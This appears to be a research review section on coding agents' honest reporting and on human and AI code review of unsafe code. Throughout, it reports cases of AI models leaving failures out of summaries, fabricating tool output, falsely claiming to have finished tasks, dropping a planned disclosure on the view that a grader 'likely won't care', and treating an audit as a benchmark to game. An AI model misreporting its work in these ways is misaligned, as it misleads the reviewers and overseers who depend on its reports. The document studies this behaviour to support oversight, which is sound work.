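### Anthropic's much lower figures

Anthropic has published far lower rates for some of its newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a document describing tests done before the model's release, includes a test of how honestly it summarizes code. The test has three steps:

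1. Anthropic gives the model the transcript of a coding session that did not fully succeed. Some tests fail, say, or a requested feature is missing, or the agent made a design decision without approval.
2. A user message then asks for a summary, as either a status report or a description for a pull request. Some versions are neutral, while others congratulate the model on a great job. None of them asks whether anything is wrong.
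3. Anthropic counts how often the summary leaves out the important problems.

Opus 4.8 left them out in 3.7% of cases, and the earlier Claude Mythos Preview in 27.6%. This is a more than sevenfold drop, though Anthropic calls it fivefold. According to a commentary by Digital Applied (2026) on the next system card, the rate was 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The commentary also gives the 3.7% figure for Opus 4.8.

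Smyth and colleagues also tested Fable 5, and 40 of its 53 incomplete reviews (75.5%) were misleading, compared with a rate of 4.6% in Anthropic's test. The tests' designs may explain the gap. In Anthropic's test, the problem is in the transcript, often as the output of a failed test, and the model only has to write a summary. In the file reviews, the agent has to notice that something is missing, such as a file it never opened, without any warning from a tool.

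Anthropic also points out two weaknesses of its test. The model summarizes a transcript it might not have produced itself, and the transcripts are shorter than many in which the problem occurs in practice. Anthropic still considers the improvement genuine, which is plausible given how large the improvement is.

An unverified invariant is more like the unopened file than the failed test, because when an agent writes an unsafe block that compiles and passes every test, nothing in the transcript looks like a failure. A model could score perfectly on Anthropic's test and still never mention that the block depends on a condition it did not check.

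### Later measures of the same problem

The honesty tests in the system cards for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 do not include the code summaries. Both cards describe a broader audit, in which one model sets up situations to test another and a judge scores the result. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran about 3,200 of these tests per model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that the model improved greatly at disclosing its own bad or lazy work, and the behaviors scored include false claims of completion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the model falsely claims to have completed tasks less often than previous models.

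Smyth and colleagues' results partly support Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 is its most honest model on such measures. Opus 5 had the lowest misleading share of the twelve models they tested, but that share was still high, at 59%.

More disclosure can also make review harder. Anthropic notes that Opus 5 sometimes confesses to problems in an over-dramatic or distracting way. Anthropic does not consider this harmful, but someone reviewing hundreds of changes may stop reading the confessions and miss an important one, such as a problem with a pointer's lifetime.

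Opus 5 also flagged every flaw in a test with small programs that mishandle data, for instance by recording a broken measurement as zero, as did Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic describes these flaws as obvious, and the evidence for each is in the code or data given to the model. The results fit the explanation that recent models are much better at reporting problems they can see than at reporting what they have not looked at.

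Agents sometimes report work they did not do. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes tests that asked models to run code, read a file or query a database when they had no tool for doing so. Mythos 5 passed 87% of these tests and Opus 4.8 passed 95%. When they failed, the models led the user to believe they had used a tool and made up the output. Anthropic chose the prompts to be difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

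An agent may notice a problem and plan to mention it, then leave it out of its report. Anthropic describes an early version of Opus 5 that realized, while auditing expenses, that it would count one receipt twice. In its visible reasoning, it decided to include both charges and note the overlap, but its final report gave the double-counted total without the note. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words, and the translation included the thought that a grader "likely won't care", though nobody had mentioned a grader. This is a single case, and such translations may be inaccurate, but the visible reasoning and the report are enough to show that the model left out the note.

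### Are agents' safety comments true?

The customary comment on an unsafe block is the natural place for an agent to state the condition it relied on. Nobody appears to have published a study of whether agents' safety comments are true, or how often agents rely on a condition without writing it down. Agents' comments about which lock protects which data, or how a program keeps its nonces unique, appear to be unstudied too.

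Such a study would be harder than the ones above. Smyth and colleagues only had to search a transcript for the text of a file, and Yang and colleagues could compare a report with the commands the agent had run. A safety comment is a claim about every possible run of the program, so the record of one session cannot confirm it. The record can at most show that the agent guessed. For example, if an agent wrote that a C library keeps a buffer alive until the session ends, but never opened the library's source or documentation, then nothing in the record supports the comment, even if it is right.

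The closest evidence comes from two smaller groups of claims within Yang and colleagues' categories. In 71 of the 339 claims (20.9%), the agent promised that the code would behave correctly under a condition it did not handle. In one case, the user wanted a list of saved sessions that excluded those belonging to the main branch. The agent reported that a function now filtered them out. It had added the filter, and its tests passed. But under one condition, another part of the code returned early, before identifying the main branch's sessions, so the filter removed nothing. A reviewer who looked only at the filter would probably have believed the report.

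In another 17 claims (5.0%), the agent stated a technical rule that was wrong. One agent said output was missing because the tool does not print its closing message in a trial run, and the user then produced a trial run in which the tool had printed it. A mistaken rule about when a C library frees its memory would be the same kind of error, but the user could not have refuted it by running the program once.

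The 339 claims include only ones that agents had already admitted were wrong or unsupported. These shares therefore show that agents make false statements about conditions, but they can't be used to estimate how often safety comments are false.

A true comment can save a reviewer a lot of work, because the reviewer can check a stated invariant instead of searching for an unknown one. Somebody still has to act on the comment, and nobody acted on the accurate one about Bun's placeholder value. A false comment may be worse than none, since it suggests that the author has already settled the question. Reviewers can't rely on the wording to tell true comments from false ones. Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer that it was unsure about.

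## What can human reviewers catch, and how much can they read?

Human reviewers are fairly good at spotting mistakes that show up in a few lines of code, but they often miss mistakes that depend on what the rest of the program does. They also have much more to read now. At one company that set out to double its engineers' output with AI, each reviewer's load doubled, and the share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment on how often people find broken invariants in unsafe, concurrent or cryptographic code that an agent wrote. The available evidence comes from older studies of human-written code and newer studies of how much review takes place.

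### Why the answer is often outside the diff

Reviewers usually work from a diff, which shows the lines an author added or removed and a few unchanged lines around them. To judge an unsafe block, a reviewer has to work out what must be true for the block to be safe, then look for anything in the program that could make it false. A diff adding auth_methods to the ssh2 wrapper would have shown a call into C and a return type. The reviewer also needed to know that the next call frees the buffer, and that fact was in another project's source code. Whether Bun's PathString was safe depended on about 70 callers.

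A diff can also break an unsafe block that it doesn't contain. Suppose a Rust type stores an array's length, and an unsafe block reads that many elements without checking bounds. If somebody edits the safe function that updates the length and makes it one too large, the diff shows only ordinary arithmetic, but the unsafe block now reads past the end of the array.

To check a lock, the reviewer has to learn which data it protects and find every place that reads or writes that data. The diff shows only the locks the author took, so the reviewer has to work out where one is missing. To rule out deadlock, the reviewer also needs to know which locks the callers already hold. To check an encryption call, the reviewer has to find everything else that uses the same key and check where each nonce comes from. That may depend partly on how the company restores its servers from backups, which is not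 in the code.

### What reviewers caught before coding agents

The most relevant field study predates coding agents. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, studied Chromium OS, Google's operating system for laptops. They searched 404,878 code reviews for comments containing security-related words, read the likely ones, and found 516 reviews in which somebody had caught a security defect. They also traced 239 security defects from the project's bug tracker to 374 changes that reviewers had approved.

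| Type of defect | Reviews that caught it | Reviews that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a dangerous function | 53 | 0 |
| Failure to release a resource properly | 71 | 4 |
| Improper synchronization | 109 | 13 |
| Race condition | 73 | 10 |
| Access outside a memory buffer | 42 | 16 |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 |
| Incorrect type conversion | 1 | 16 |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 |

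Paul and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much code a reviewer has to understand. A reviewer can spot a dangerous function or a miscalculated buffer size from a few lines. Noticing that a program uses memory after freeing it requires knowing when any other part of the program might free that memory.

The table does not give detection rates, because the researchers collected the caught and missed defects separately. Their search words also included "race", "deadlock" and "strcpy", which made it easier to find reviews that caught those problems. A comment such as "hasn't this been freed already?" would not have matched any of the search words. A missed defect counts only if somebody found it later, which is less likely for a race that almost never causes a failure. The good results for concurrency may therefore look better than they should. The poor result for freed memory is probably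 exaggerated too, but the gap is probably too wide for the choice of search words to explain all of it.

Reviewers were also more likely to miss a defect when the change touched more directories and, surprisingly, when they had done more reviews. Perhaps the busiest reviewers read each change less carefully, but the study cannot establish that.

Reviewers can miss a flaw on a single line if they are not looking for it. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 developers to review a 160-line Java change with two planted flaws. One flaw protected passwords with MD5, a hash function that cryptographers broke long ago. Of the 33 developers given no special instructions, 7 found it (21%), compared with 25 of the 41 told to look for security issues (61%). The other flaw wrote a user's password to an error log, and the same instruction raised detection from 1 of 33 developers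 to 19 of 41.

Adding a security checklist made no significant difference, even when the researchers tailored it to the flaws in the change. Some developers did not know that MD5 was unsafe. One developer who missed that flaw wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment."

Telling reviewers what to worry about seems to help a lot, so an author who writes "this relies on the nonce never repeating" may help the reviewer. But Braz and colleagues tested only a general instruction, and a reviewer who knows about MD5 can recognize it by name, which isn't enough to find a repeated nonce.

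### Can reviewers tell a true explanation from a false one?

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. Each was shown a series of short functions, with a model-written assertion about each function's result, and judged whether the assertions were correct. Participants accepted 74% of the correct assertions but rejected only 49% of the wrong ones, about what random guessing would achieve. They were equally confident when judging correct and wrong assertions, at around 4 on a scale from 0 to 5. More experienced programmers did no better.

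Participants did worst on a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. Of those who saw the correct assertion, 92% accepted it. The incorrect assertion fails on a correct result if the first list contains a shared element twice, and only 10% of those who saw it noticed the error. Participants who wrongly accepted an assertion took 97 seconds on average, compared with 123 seconds for those who caught the error.

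Plain-English comments on some of the assertions did not improve accuracy overall. Participants who read comments that left out one of an assertion's conditions were significantly less accurate than those who read exact comments, and more confident than those who had no comment (4.25 compared with 3.99). They also took longer than participants without a comment, apparently because they spent time on an explanation that didn't help them.

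This result is worrying for reviewers of unsafe code, because a safety comment that lists only two of the three conditions an unsafe block needs is incomplete in the same way. The experiment varied how complete the explanations were, not how confident they sounded, and nobody has repeated it with safety comments. Participants could also see the whole function, whereas a reviewer of an unsafe block may have to find the relevant code.

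In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), participants trusted the AI reviewer more when its explanations appeared beside the relevant lines, and that added trust is useful if the explanations are right.

Most of the 239 practitioners surveyed for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reported lower initial trust in AI-authored pull requests than in human ones. But they reported using much the same range of checks on both, so their distrust doesn't seem to lead to different kinds of checking.

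### How long careful reading takes

Kaufman and Murali's participants spent an average of 133.5 seconds on each question. At that pace, one person would need about 480 hours, or twelve working weeks, to judge each of Bun's roughly 13,000 unsafe blocks once. The real figure is surely higher, because an unsafe block usually depends on more code than a short Python function does. A small team could still manage it. Keeping up with later changes is harder, since Bun's agent account made 15,800 commits in one month.

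### The company that doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happens to review when output rises. In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company gave the researchers its records on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

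The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers did not reach it by splitting their work into smaller pieces. To estimate how much of the increase was due to AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using AI tools with the change over the same months among developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold at the level of use in April 2026. They are more certain that AI raised output than of how much it did, because developers chose when to start using it.

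| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company tripled, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. People seem to be limited in how much careful review they can do, though a reviewer who approves a change without comment may still have read it closely.

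Pull requests the company labeled as AI-written were as likely to get a human review as other pull requests by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more comments. But by the end, about 90% of all pull requests had the label, and people were reviewing a smaller share of pull requests overall than before.

Careful review also stayed slow. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received written comments took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company shortened its overall delays by putting fewer changes through careful review.

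### Reading the revert rate

Even so, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier one fell slightly. He and colleagues also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. Within a week of an AI-labeled change, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature. The extra bug fixes therefore seem to reflect these developers being busier in general.

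Output doubled but reverts did not rise as fast, and there is a good case for finding this reassuring. If agents had been writing much worse code and reviewers had been letting it through, some of it should have broken within days, and developers would have had to revert it. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people no longer did, or perhaps human review had never prevented many of the failures that lead to a revert.

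But developers revert a change because somebody noticed a problem. A data race, or a flaw like the one in ssh2's auth_methods, may go unnoticed for years. Developers also often fix such flaws without reverting anything. Bun's team repaired PathString with a new pull request, so a revert count would have missed that known flaw. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures miss defects and incidents, and that a growing number of pull requests dilutes the revert share.

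Another reason for caution is that the company's code is mainly in Ruby, TypeScript, Python and Go. These languages manage memory automatically, so its developers rarely risk freeing a buffer too early. The flat revert rate is therefore decent evidence that the company's ordinary features kept working, but hardly any evidence about unsafe code.

### Review in open-source projects

Review has also declined in public repositories. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organizations that develop AI. Somebody other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI use. The number of comments per line fell much more. By June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines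 on AI-assisted changes as reviewers had written in early 2024, and 46% as many on other changes. Some of that drop may come from wordier code, which spreads the same number of comments over more lines.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-generated pull requests across GitHub get no review, and that AI agents do most of the reviewing that does happen. Human-written pull requests in the same repositories were more likely to get feedback directly from people, so GitHub's many one-person projects, which have nobody else to ask, don't fully explain the lack of human review. The researchers also warn that people often comment on an agent's pull request to give the agent its next instruction, so a count of human comments can overstate human oversight.

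*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that when people worked without AI, changes from contributors who owned little of the code took longer to merge. When they worked with AI, such contributors got approval faster than core members did, and with less scrutiny. Newcomers are the least likely to know a project's unwritten invariants, so their changes to code that depends on those invariants should get more scrutiny than core members' changes.

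In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 77.8% of 239 practitioners said that more pull requests have needed review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

### What the Linux kernel, Rust and LLVM require

Three projects with a great deal of low-level code have responded with written rules. The table gives the main points as of late 2026.

| | Linux kernel | Rust's main repository | LLVM |
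|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Maintainers want to know, but no longer require a tag | Required, with a label on AI-created pull requests | Required, naming the tool |
| Who answers for a patch | The person who signs off | The author; the reviewer must also fully understand the code | The contributor |
| Safety comments | The AI guidance has no rule | AI may not write them | LLVM is mostly C++, which has no unsafe blocks |
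| Limits on AI contributions | Agents may not sign off patches | Changes must be very unlikely to affect soundness; merging stops if AI creates more than half | Newcomers should start small |

LLVM adopted its rules because low-value AI-assisted contributions increased during 2025, according to its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. Contributors must read everything a model wrote before asking anyone else to, and must be able to answer questions about it. Under the policy, "the contributor is always the author and is fully accountable for their contributions." It's FOSS's *Open Source Project LLVM Says Yes to AI-Generated Code* adds that contributors must name the tool, for example in the commit message.

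The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* likewise makes a person responsible for reviewing the code and "taking full responsibility for the contribution". It also comes closest to requiring authors to disclose what they have not verified. An assistant that finds and fixes a bug must state explicitly if it could not build the fix, test it or reproduce the bug, because "maintainers currently waste too much time analyzing unverified reports and untested fixes." The rule covers bug fixes, not new features. It concerns tests that the author did not run, so a fix can comply with the rule and pass every test, yet still depend on a lock that nobody mentioned.

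The Linux kernel has relaxed its disclosure rule for AI-assisted patches. In September 2026 its guidance still asked for an "Assisted-by: LLM" line on each patch. A July proposal by Brauner (2026), in *coding-assistants*, had objected that naming models gave their makers free advertising, and the discussion mentioned a maintainer who was already deleting the tags. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, reported the end of the requirement in October. Maintainers still want the information, but in the cover letter that introduces a set of patches, according to an LWN article quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). LPAR complains that nobody will readily be able to tell whether AI wrote a defective line. The objection is fair, because the commit history travels with the code and a cover letter generally does not. The change will also make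 it harder for researchers to find out whether AI-written kernel code has more races than the rest.

Rust's rules deal most directly with unverifiable code. Five teams adopted them in August 2026 (Nelson, 2026, *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*), and they apply only to the repository that holds the compiler and standard library. The Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* allows AI-created code as an experiment if a reviewer has agreed in advance to look at it and it is "extremely unlikely" to make the project unsound. Project members may make exceptions, but the policy strongly discourages them because models easily produce code that looks right and "soundness is hard to test."

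The ban on AI-written safety comments applies even if a person edits them. Someone who writes the comment from scratch has to think about why the block is safe, so a reviewer can at least ask a person who once had an explanation. The contributor could still ask a model privately and reword its explanation. According to the policy, many of its clauses are unenforceable, and the aim is instead "to remove plausible deniability", so that anyone who breaks them does so knowingly.

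Rust also forbids teams from replacing human review with AI review. The company described by He and colleagues largely made that replacement. If AI creates more than half of the pull requests merged in a six-week window, Rust stops merging AI-created ones for at least ten days. A volunteer project can turn work away like this much more easily than a company that has promised to double its output.

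## How well do AI reviewers find broken invariants?

AI reviewers can find broken invariants that people overlooked for years, and in the most careful test so far, almost everything they reported was real. But nobody knows what share of all broken invariants they find, because no real library comes with a complete list of its defects. On a benchmark with known answers, models released in early 2026 were only slightly better than chance at telling vulnerable Rust programs from patched ones. AI reviewers also tend to look only for certain kinds of error, and they rarely examine safety contracts unless asked.

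### Twenty-four audits of one library

In November 2026 Momeu and Sen, who had reported the use-after-free in ssh2, published a study of how well agents audit Rust wrappers around C libraries. They had agents audit the same version of git2, the wrapper for libgit2, 24 times. Each agent worked in a container with the source code, Miri and the sanitizers. It could read anything online but not post, and it chose what to examine. The agents looked for defects by reading the Rust and C code, without a fuzzer or static analyzer, and could then write and run a program to demonstrate what they found.

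Two models took part, Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The researchers varied a file of guidance that had up to four parts:

- Objectives: look for undefined behavior, incomplete safety contracts, and places where the wrapper behaves differently from the C library.
- Hazards: a list of nine ways such code goes wrong, for example when a C function keeps a pointer to a Rust value that later moves.
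- Evidence rules: each finding must cover one real defect, repeat no other finding, claim no more than its evidence shows, and include the strongest evidence the defect allows, preferably a program that triggers it.
- Target: do not stop before filing 25 findings that meet the rules.

The table gives the results for three audits of each kind. A new defect is one that nobody had reported on git2's public issue tracker.

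| Model | Guidance | New defects in each audit | Findings that met the evidence rules | Average cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | None | 15, 19, 28 | 51% | $9.46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | All four parts | 12, 18, 16 | 81% | $10.20 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | None | 18, 0, 14 | 31% | $0.93 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Objectives only | 7, 1, 5 | 40% | $0.47 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Hazards only | 17, 17, 15 | 17% | $1.44 |
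| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Evidence rules only | 2, 7, 9 | 78% | $0.52 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Target only | 30, 30, 22 | 35% | $3.02 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | All four parts | 14, 20, 18 | 74% | $2.87 |

Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, graded all 838 findings by reading the code and the saved evidence. It was not told which model or guidance had produced each one. Opus 5.5 then graded a sample of 77 findings without access to the first grades.

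### Why so few findings were false

Fable 5.2 judged only one of the 838 findings false. The agent had flagged a function because it stops the program in a situation where the function's documentation says it will. Fable 5.2 could not determine whether another nine findings were real, and it considered 46 of the real ones trivial. By comparison, about half the alerts from Yin and colleagues' static analyzer were correct.

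The figure somewhat overstates the agents' skill, because the 838 findings describe just 116 different defects. Many of these were already public, and a bug that somebody else has confirmed is easy to report correctly. Momeu and Sen had posted some of them after earlier audits on the issue tracker, which the agents could read. In 15 of DeepSeek's 18 audits, the agent stated in its reasoning that it was taking part in a benchmark. Some of these agents concluded that the open issues were the answers and worked through them before searching for anything else.

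The grading also depended on two models from one company, and the second grader was one of the two models under test. No person graded the findings. But other evidence supports the result, at least for memory errors. The agents found 36 different cases of undefined behavior, and for 29 of these, at least one audit saved a report from a sanitizer or Miri. When other agents reran the programs saved with a random sample of findings, 31 of 33 fully reproduced the stated result.

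### Why nobody knows how much the agents missed

Researchers can measure precision by checking whether each finding is real. To measure recall, they would also need to know about the defects that no agent reported, and nobody has a list of those for git2.

The overlap between audits at least shows that a single audit misses a lot. The 24 audits found 51 new defects, of which 15 turned up in only one audit and 14 in at least half of the audits. DeepSeek's three unguided audits had no new defect in common, and one only restated public issues. Several cheap audits together therefore find more than any one of them. Momeu and Sen suggest, but have not tested, that repeating an audit is a better use of money than lengthening it.

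More time might not help, because agents tend to stop early, and no audit used its full budget. When DeepSeek was given a target number of findings, every audit found more new defects than any unguided DeepSeek audit. No other single piece of guidance had this effect. The target did not work on Opus 5.5, which filed 26 findings and stopped after 16 minutes when asked for at least 60.

Other kinds of guidance helped less than one might expect. Listing the hazards made DeepSeek's audits more similar, but none was better than its best unguided audit. Naming the objectives and ruling out all others seemed to make agents search less widely. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) likewise reports that the simplest of four approaches worked best for finding code that breaks its own invariants.

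Overlap between audits cannot reveal a defect that every audit missed, and such defects exist. *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, a category.xyz company blog post about the Monad blockchain, describes undefined behavior in C++ that ordinary review by Claude missed. Engineers found it only when they tried to prove the code correct.

### Agents rarely check safety contracts

AI reviewers can miss a whole class of defects, as they did with git2's safety contracts. Without guidance, Opus 5.5 filed no findings about the contracts. DeepSeek's only findings about them restated a public issue about missing safety comments. Someone comparing these audits would have seen them agree and might have concluded that the contracts were fine.

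When the guidance named contracts, the agents examined them, but no audit found more than three defects. Across the study, the agents produced 17 findings about contracts, nine of which are supported only by argument. Only six include a program that follows an unsafe function's documentation and still causes undefined behavior. Four of those six show the same omission in the documentation of a function called from_raw, which does not say that the function takes ownership of the pointer it receives. A caller who follows the documentation could therefore cause the object to be freed twice.

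The two graders disagreed about most of these 17 findings. Fable 5.2 rated 14 of them trivial, while Opus 5.5 rated 14 real, two trivial and one false. They agreed on 47 of the 50 findings in the random sample, which covered all kinds of defects.

The disagreement may be more about importance than about facts. An incomplete contract does no harm until somebody writes a caller that relies on it, so a grader can reasonably see it as either a gap in the documentation or a bug. Treating it as a bug is safer if agents write the callers, because an agent can write code that appears to meet every documented condition, and a reviewer who compares the code with the incomplete contract will find nothing wrong.

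### What happens when agents must prove their findings

Agents often recognize a memory error without running anything. Across the study, 505 findings concerned defects for which at least one audit had saved a report from a sanitizer or Miri. For 231 of these findings, the agent ran nothing and either argued from the code or pointed to an existing public report. Fable 5.2 judged all 231 real, but a maintainer who receives such a finding must either trust the agent or check it themselves.

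Momeu and Sen found that agents can supply the evidence but mostly don't unless told to. Opus 5.5 saved a sanitizer's report for three of the 99 findings it made without guidance. The share of findings that met the evidence rules was at most 51% in any group of audits run without the rules and at least 74% in every group run with them.

The rules made findings more useful to maintainers but did not help agents find more defects. With the rules alone, DeepSeek's audits found two, seven and nine new defects, and the agents also did not file some real ones. With all the guidance, Opus 5.5 listed 91 suspicions it had decided not to file, and 28 of them were real defects, compared with 13 of 124 without guidance. Often the agent had suspected correctly but had failed to write a program that demonstrated the defect.

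### What earlier reviewers had missed

Momeu and Sen then used what they had learned to audit 16 widely used Rust libraries, each with between 8.9 million and 1.5 billion downloads. They confirmed 284 defects, of which 225 were undefined behavior, 36 were incomplete contracts and 23 were differences from the underlying code. Every library had at least three defects. The median audit cost $44 at the prices model providers charge.

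By late November, the researchers had reported 83 of the defects. Maintainers had fixed 26 of these and rejected none. The other 57 were still open, so maintainers may still reject some of them. Another 30 defects had already been fixed independently. The researchers chose not to report 51 because they were already known or too minor. The minor ones included 23 of the 36 incomplete contracts, so on contracts the researchers' view was closer to Fable 5.2's.

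Most of these libraries predate coding agents, so the defects also show what human reviewers and ordinary tests had missed. One was in Rust's openssl library, in code that checks whether a certificate is valid:

1. A program calls init with a certificate. OpenSSL, the C library underneath, stores a pointer to it.
2. When init finishes, a cleanup step clears some of the stored pointers but not the one to the certificate.
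3. The program frees the certificate, which the Rust compiler allows because init has returned.
4. The program calls verify_cert, which follows the old pointer and writes to freed memory.

The wrapper's author knew that verify_cert works only inside a call to init, and a comment on the function says so. But the function is not marked unsafe, so nothing stops a program from calling it later. A reviewer who saw the comment could have asked what happens if a caller ignores it. The maintainers fixed the bug by making the cleanup step clear the certificate pointer too, so a late call returns an error.

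An audit of the Linux kernel layer that lets drivers written in Rust use the kernel's C code found 15 defects in under two hours, including 11 cases of undefined behavior. None is known to be reachable by an ordinary program, because each requires kernel code that uses the layer in a particular way. Most of the defects in the 16 libraries also require a program that misuses the library, so few are security holes by themselves.

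### Other audits of existing code

Several other groups report similar successes. Momeu and Sen describe a June 2026 account by Sergey Davidoff, a Rust developer known as Shnatsel. He used a coding agent and a prompt he published to audit Rust libraries, some of which wrap C code. He confirmed the findings with Miri, sanitizers and Valgrind, a tool that detects memory errors in compiled programs. His account supports the view that an agent can find such bugs without a fuzzer or static analyzer, but it doesn't measure how much two audits of the same code would differ.

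In *rust-in-peace*, an August message to the oss-security mailing list, Sergei G (2026) described an agent-assisted search for bugs in popular Rust projects. The search had produced 63 findings that he confirmed with a working demonstration, 71 reports to maintainers, and 33 fixes or other resolutions. Six of the bugs were in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The findings range from crashes and slow algorithms to unsound interfaces, so only some concern the invariants of unsafe code.

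His process discards or downgrades any candidate that lacks a working demonstration, because he considers unconfirmed findings the main source of noise in AI-assisted security work. This is a sensible way to protect maintainers' time, but it loses the kind of real defect that Opus 5.5 suspected but could not demonstrate. It also favors bugs that are easy to trigger. A race that needs a rare ordering of threads, or a nonce that repeats only after a server restores a backup, would be much harder to demonstrate than a crash on a malformed file. Momeu and Sen's rules allow weaker evidence if a program cannot trigger the defect, such as a record that a second agent tried to refute the finding and failed.

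Microsoft's FORGE Lab has used an AI system to scan some of the most closely reviewed low-level code. *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* (Bae, 2026) describes several errors in that library, some of which let safe code cause undefined behavior. In each, unsafe code wrongly relied on other code not stopping partway through with an error, on a caller's own implementation of an operation being correct, or on the underlying system behaving as expected. *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes work with a version of the same system that led to 38 merged fixes. The lab also built eight exploits that give an ordinary user full control of a machine.

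These results show that AI review finds serious bugs that people had missed. None of them measures how many bugs remain, and people publish successful searches more often than unsuccessful ones.

### A benchmark with known answers

*RUSTMIZAN* (2026) tests how well models find 42 published memory-safety vulnerabilities in Rust libraries, 35 of which also have a patched version. Two people checked the location of each vulnerability. The researchers prepared each program in up to three forms, containing the whole library, only the relevant file, or only the relevant function and what it needs to compile. An agent with command-line access had to decide whether each program was vulnerable and, if so, where.

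Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged whether a program was vulnerable 56% to 65% of the time. A model that always answered "vulnerable" would score roughly 55%, because seven of the vulnerabilities have no patched version and so slightly more than half of the programs are vulnerable. The models were worse at finding the vulnerable lines, with F1 scores of around 20%. They located the error much better when they saw only the relevant function, but a reviewer doesn't usually know in advance which function that is.

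The benchmark's older models probably explain some of the gap between this result and the one false finding in 838, but the tasks also differ. An agent auditing git2 could report any of dozens of defects and ignore whatever it was unsure about. In the benchmark, an agent had to judge every program, including patched ones that may differ from the vulnerable version by only a line or two. A patched program might also contain another real bug, and an agent that found it would be marked wrong for calling the program vulnerable.

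Reviewing a new change is more like the benchmark, because the reviewer has to decide whether this particular code is safe. Models asked for such verdicts can raise many false alarms, as they did when predicting data races. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked models whether code met its requirements, and reports that more elaborate prompts can make them criticize correct code more often.

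Models also tended to rely on the comments and names in the code. When the researchers added misleading comments and reassuring names without changing what the programs did, the models' F1 score for finding the vulnerable lines fell from around 20% to around 15%, a relative drop of about 27%. A false safety comment could therefore mislead an AI reviewer as well as a human one.

### Does a reviewer share the author's blind spots?

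In many projects, including Bun's port to Rust, the same model writes the code and reviews it in a separate session. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which argues for checking code against a written specification, objects that models from one family have the same training data and so will miss the same errors. Two reviewers that each miss 30% of errors would together miss only 9% if their misses were independent, but still 30% if they missed the same ones.

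The experiments so far only partly support this argument. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models write solutions to 116 programming-contest problems, then had each model review its own solutions and the other's. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run anything, and had to return a complete program.

| Author | Reviewer | Correct before review | Correct after review | Drafts repaired | Working drafts broken |
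|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 repaired 21 of its own 33 failed drafts, so it could catch many of its own mistakes. Claude repaired 26 of the same 33, but it was also the stronger programmer on these problems. GPT-5.5 and Claude each repaired three of Claude's ten failed drafts. The reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as whether it comes from a different company than the model that wrote the code.

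The broken drafts show the risk of letting a reviewing agent edit code directly. In one, GPT-5.5 removed a check that its own solution needed for an edge case. In unsafe code, the same edit could introduce undefined behavior without failing a test. Requiring a complete program probably encouraged unnecessary rewriting, and a reviewer that only leaves comments could not break code this way.

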